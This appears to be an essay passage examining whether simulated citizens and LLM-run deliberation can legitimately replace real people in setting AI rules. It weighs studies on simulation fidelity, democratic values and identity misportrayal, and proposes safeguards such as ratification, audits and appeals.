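Leike also warned that it would be hard to simulate people changing their minds, and later experiments support this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used records from 498 real respondents to recreate the 2017 South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. In the real panel, support for finishing the reactors, among people who took a side, was 59.3% before the three-day discussion and 59.2% after. All six language models produced simulated panels that ended with a majority against. Much of this movement didn't depend on hearing other people's arguments, since the results were similar when the simulated citizens couldn't see one another's messages. However, Leike's full method remains untested, because these personas contained only five traits and nobody had trained the models on recorded deliberations.

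*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 runs with groups of five simulated participants, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In the runs that included a discussion, the simulated groups argued about as respectfully and thoroughly as people do. But their opinions started only about a third as far apart as those of real participants. People's views moved closer together during discussion, while the simulated views moved slightly apart. Personas based on real survey answers made the groups more diverse than human ones, but did not improve the main measure of reasoning, which is how closely agreement about reasons matches agreement about policies.

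Flechtner concludes that simulated democratic deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind". The measured differences don't establish this, because a better simulation might remove them. Showing a difference in kind requires an argument that even a perfect simulation would lack something.

Simulated assemblies could still be useful for research, where nobody has to accept their verdicts. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* recommends them as a supplement to human deliberation. Trainee facilitators could practise on a simulated group, then repeat the discussion with a different approach. Health officials facing an epidemic could simulate a debate about quarantine within minutes and use the transcript to start consultations with real communities within days. Researchers could also test different assembly designs, since they can rarely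 afford to run dozens of real assemblies for an experiment.

These uses mainly produce a list of arguments. A reader can judge an argument on its merits whether a person or a language model produced it, but a vote count means little unless the reader knows whose votes they are. Still, a reader can't easily tell which arguments are missing. The Korean researchers, who also favour using simulations to find arguments, had no data to test whether the arguments reflected those of real people.

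### Whether the procedure matters apart from the result

Suppose that a simulation could predict the result of every referendum exactly. Most people would probably still object if a government stopped holding referendums and announced the predictions instead. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, offer an explanation. They identify six democratic values, three of which matter apart from the quality of the decisions:

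- **Equality:** everyone has an equal right to contribute to decisions about how power is used.
- **Authorisation:** those who hold power have permission from the people they act for, and must answer to them.
- **Participation:** taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.

The other three are practical benefits. Democratic procedures help opponents compromise and give losers a reason to accept defeat, they let people change their views by meeting those who disagree, and they combine knowledge spread among many people.

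Lazar and Manuali then consider AI agents that vote on people's behalf, and assume for the sake of argument that the agents work well. They think such agents are worth trying, and that they might represent citizens more faithfully than politicians do. But citizens can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. If the agent extrapolates from an old survey, it also treats their preferences as fixed. Updating the survey would solve only part of this problem, because people still wouldn't have the experience of meeting an opponent and coming to see the question differently.

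People who lose a simulated vote would also have less reason to accept the outcome. Anyone can check a majority vote by recounting it. But a language model's decision may change with a random setting, and nobody can fully inspect how the model reached it. Counting the simulated votes in public would let people check the total, but not how the model produced each vote.

Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that this argument is weaker for chatbots than for governments, because equality and authorisation matter much more for the state's coercive power than for a chatbot's conversational norms. Nobody has a democratic right to vote on how long an AI system's replies should be, and a user who dislikes the default can often change it. The argument is stronger when users can't change a rule, when the rule affects people who don't use the system, or when the question divides society, as abortion does.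 Leike's proposal is mainly meant for these harder questions.

### Refusing, objecting and speaking for oneself

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) examined 16 proposals and products that would replace human participants with language models. The most common reason given for doing so was speed, followed by lower cost and more diverse data, and then protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might solve problems such as invented facts and poor coverage of minority opinion. Their deeper objection is that simulated participants lack the power that real ones have, to some degree, over a project.

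A real participant can withhold information, leave, complain, or report unethical research to a regulator or a newspaper. For example, a widow asked to compare two replies to a grieving user might refuse and say that no company should sell this service. A model could be prompted to simulate the same refusal, and its simulations might even correctly predict how many real widows would refuse. But if a real widow refuses, the developer does not get her answer, whereas the developer could ignore a simulated refusal, rewrite the prompt and run it again.

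How much power people lose depends on whom the simulation replaces. A paid annotator who chooses between two answers has little influence on a project, and Agnew and colleagues warn against calling such shallow involvement participation. Replacing her takes away less power than replacing a member of an assembly that can change the question. Some people may also be glad to avoid reading distressing material, but Agnew and colleagues suggest asking them whether they want to give up the role instead of assuming so.

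Another objection is that a simulation may portray a group as outsiders see it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. Online text seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns about blind people partly from what sighted people write about them. The researchers therefore collected answers for each identity both from members of the group and from outsiders imitating them.

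When asked what life is like for people with impaired vision, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The models' answers were also less varied than those of real members of nearly every group. However, the researchers found no such resemblance when the models labelled or rephrased short texts. Those tasks are closer to preference labelling, but still not the same as choosing between replies to a personal problem.

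Better training might correct these errors. Wang and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities, which is roughly the kind of data Leike's third step would use. But they argue that it would still matter whom developers had excluded, and why. Sighted researchers have blindfolded people to simulate blindness instead of working with blind people, and others have often spoken for disabled people in ways that displaced disabled people's own priorities. A more accurate simulation would mislead less, but someone else would still decide when to consult blind people.

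Leike proposes recording new deliberations and retraining the model when people change their minds, but someone would only notice the change by continuing to ask real people.

### The same objections applied to MRP

MRP also assigns opinions to people nobody asked, as Kastellec and colleagues did for Alaska and Hawaii. Nobody there had agreed to be represented, had a chance to refuse, or could change the estimate by changing their mind. Few people would call small area estimation wrong for that reason, so the objections to simulation must depend on something more specific than attributing opinions to a group without asking its members.

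An MRP estimate has a more traceable sample than Leike's plan. A critic with the data can rerun the estimate without one poll and see what changes. In Leike's plan, the developer knows whose deliberations went into the fine-tuning. But the writers of the model's earlier training text never agreed to answer questions about AI, and nobody can easily work out how much any of them influenced a particular verdict.

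MRP also differs in that it reports its error. Its intervals are imperfect, but readers can see from a wide one that they should ask people in that state before relying on the estimate. They can't tell when to do this for a simulated verdict unless researchers have measured the panel's error against real people.

The most important difference is how people use the result. An MRP figure is an estimate and doesn't determine who takes office. If a state cancelled a referendum because MRP could predict the result to within a point, voters could object that they had lost their chance to authorise the decision, much as they could if the state had used a language model.

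Estimates can still have great power over people. The Census Bureau's poverty figures help determine how much funding places receive, though most residents never answered the survey. But these figures only estimate how many people are poor, and elected representatives decided that poverty should affect funding. When a simulated assembly decides what a chatbot may say about abortion, its output serves as both the estimate and the political decision.

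The distinction is easy to miss in preference training. A developer may think of simulated labels as estimates of what people want, but in ordinary training each simulated comparison changes the reward model as much as a real one does, without any adjustment for its probable error. In effect, the estimates are counted as votes, and 10,000 simulated comparisons can outweigh the judgments of 500 real people even if nobody decided that they should.

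### Giving real people a say over the simulation

One response is to have real people ratify the results. A simulation could draft a rule for replies about grief, and the developer would adopt it only if a random sample of the people affected approved. This gives them a real veto and takes much less work than drafting every rule themselves. Lazar and Manuali discuss an experiment in which a language model wrote statements to represent people's views on abortion policy, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. They reply that people might be more critical if more were at stake, and might have preferred statements they never saw. A ratification vote should therefore include serious alternatives, preferably some written by members of the group.

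Approval also doesn't show that people have understood one another. In experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of common ground, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner objects that the system may simply have found wording that everyone could tolerate. This is a good objection if the aim is to change how people reason together, but it matters less if the group needs only an acceptable rule, because real people stated their views and judged the results.

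Another response is to have members of a group audit the simulation. Agnew and colleagues propose that participants help to set a project's agenda, then monitor the simulations that stand in for them and have a way to seek redress. Members can find faults that don't show up in statistics. A simulated blind person might choose the same immigration policy as most blind people while giving reasons none of those people would recognise. Audits can be fairly small. If 5% of the simulated verdicts misrepresent the group, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But auditors may disagree about what counts as misrepresentation, and the audit gives them little power unless they can stop the developer from using the simulation.

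People could also have a right to contest individual decisions, as with Leike's button. In Leike's design, a complaint starts a discussion instead of adding a vote, so the most persistent complainers don't automatically win. But the first appeal goes to another simulation, and a human sees the case only if that simulation disagrees with ChatGPT. If both have the same wrong idea of what women over 70 want, the simulation will reject a woman's complaint about that mistake, and no human will see it. The developer could reduce this problem by sending a random share of the rejected complaints to human reviewers, including members of the group concerned. People who don't use the chatbot would need another way to object.

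None of these safeguards specifies who decides which questions a simulation may settle. Leike says that people should always take part in important decisions, but someone has to judge which decisions are important. If the company decides, it can send a question to the simulation whenever real people might give an inconvenient answer. A real assembly could instead list the kinds of question that always require human deliberation and review the list every year or two. That would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each time, but the assembly would have to settle only one question rather than millions.
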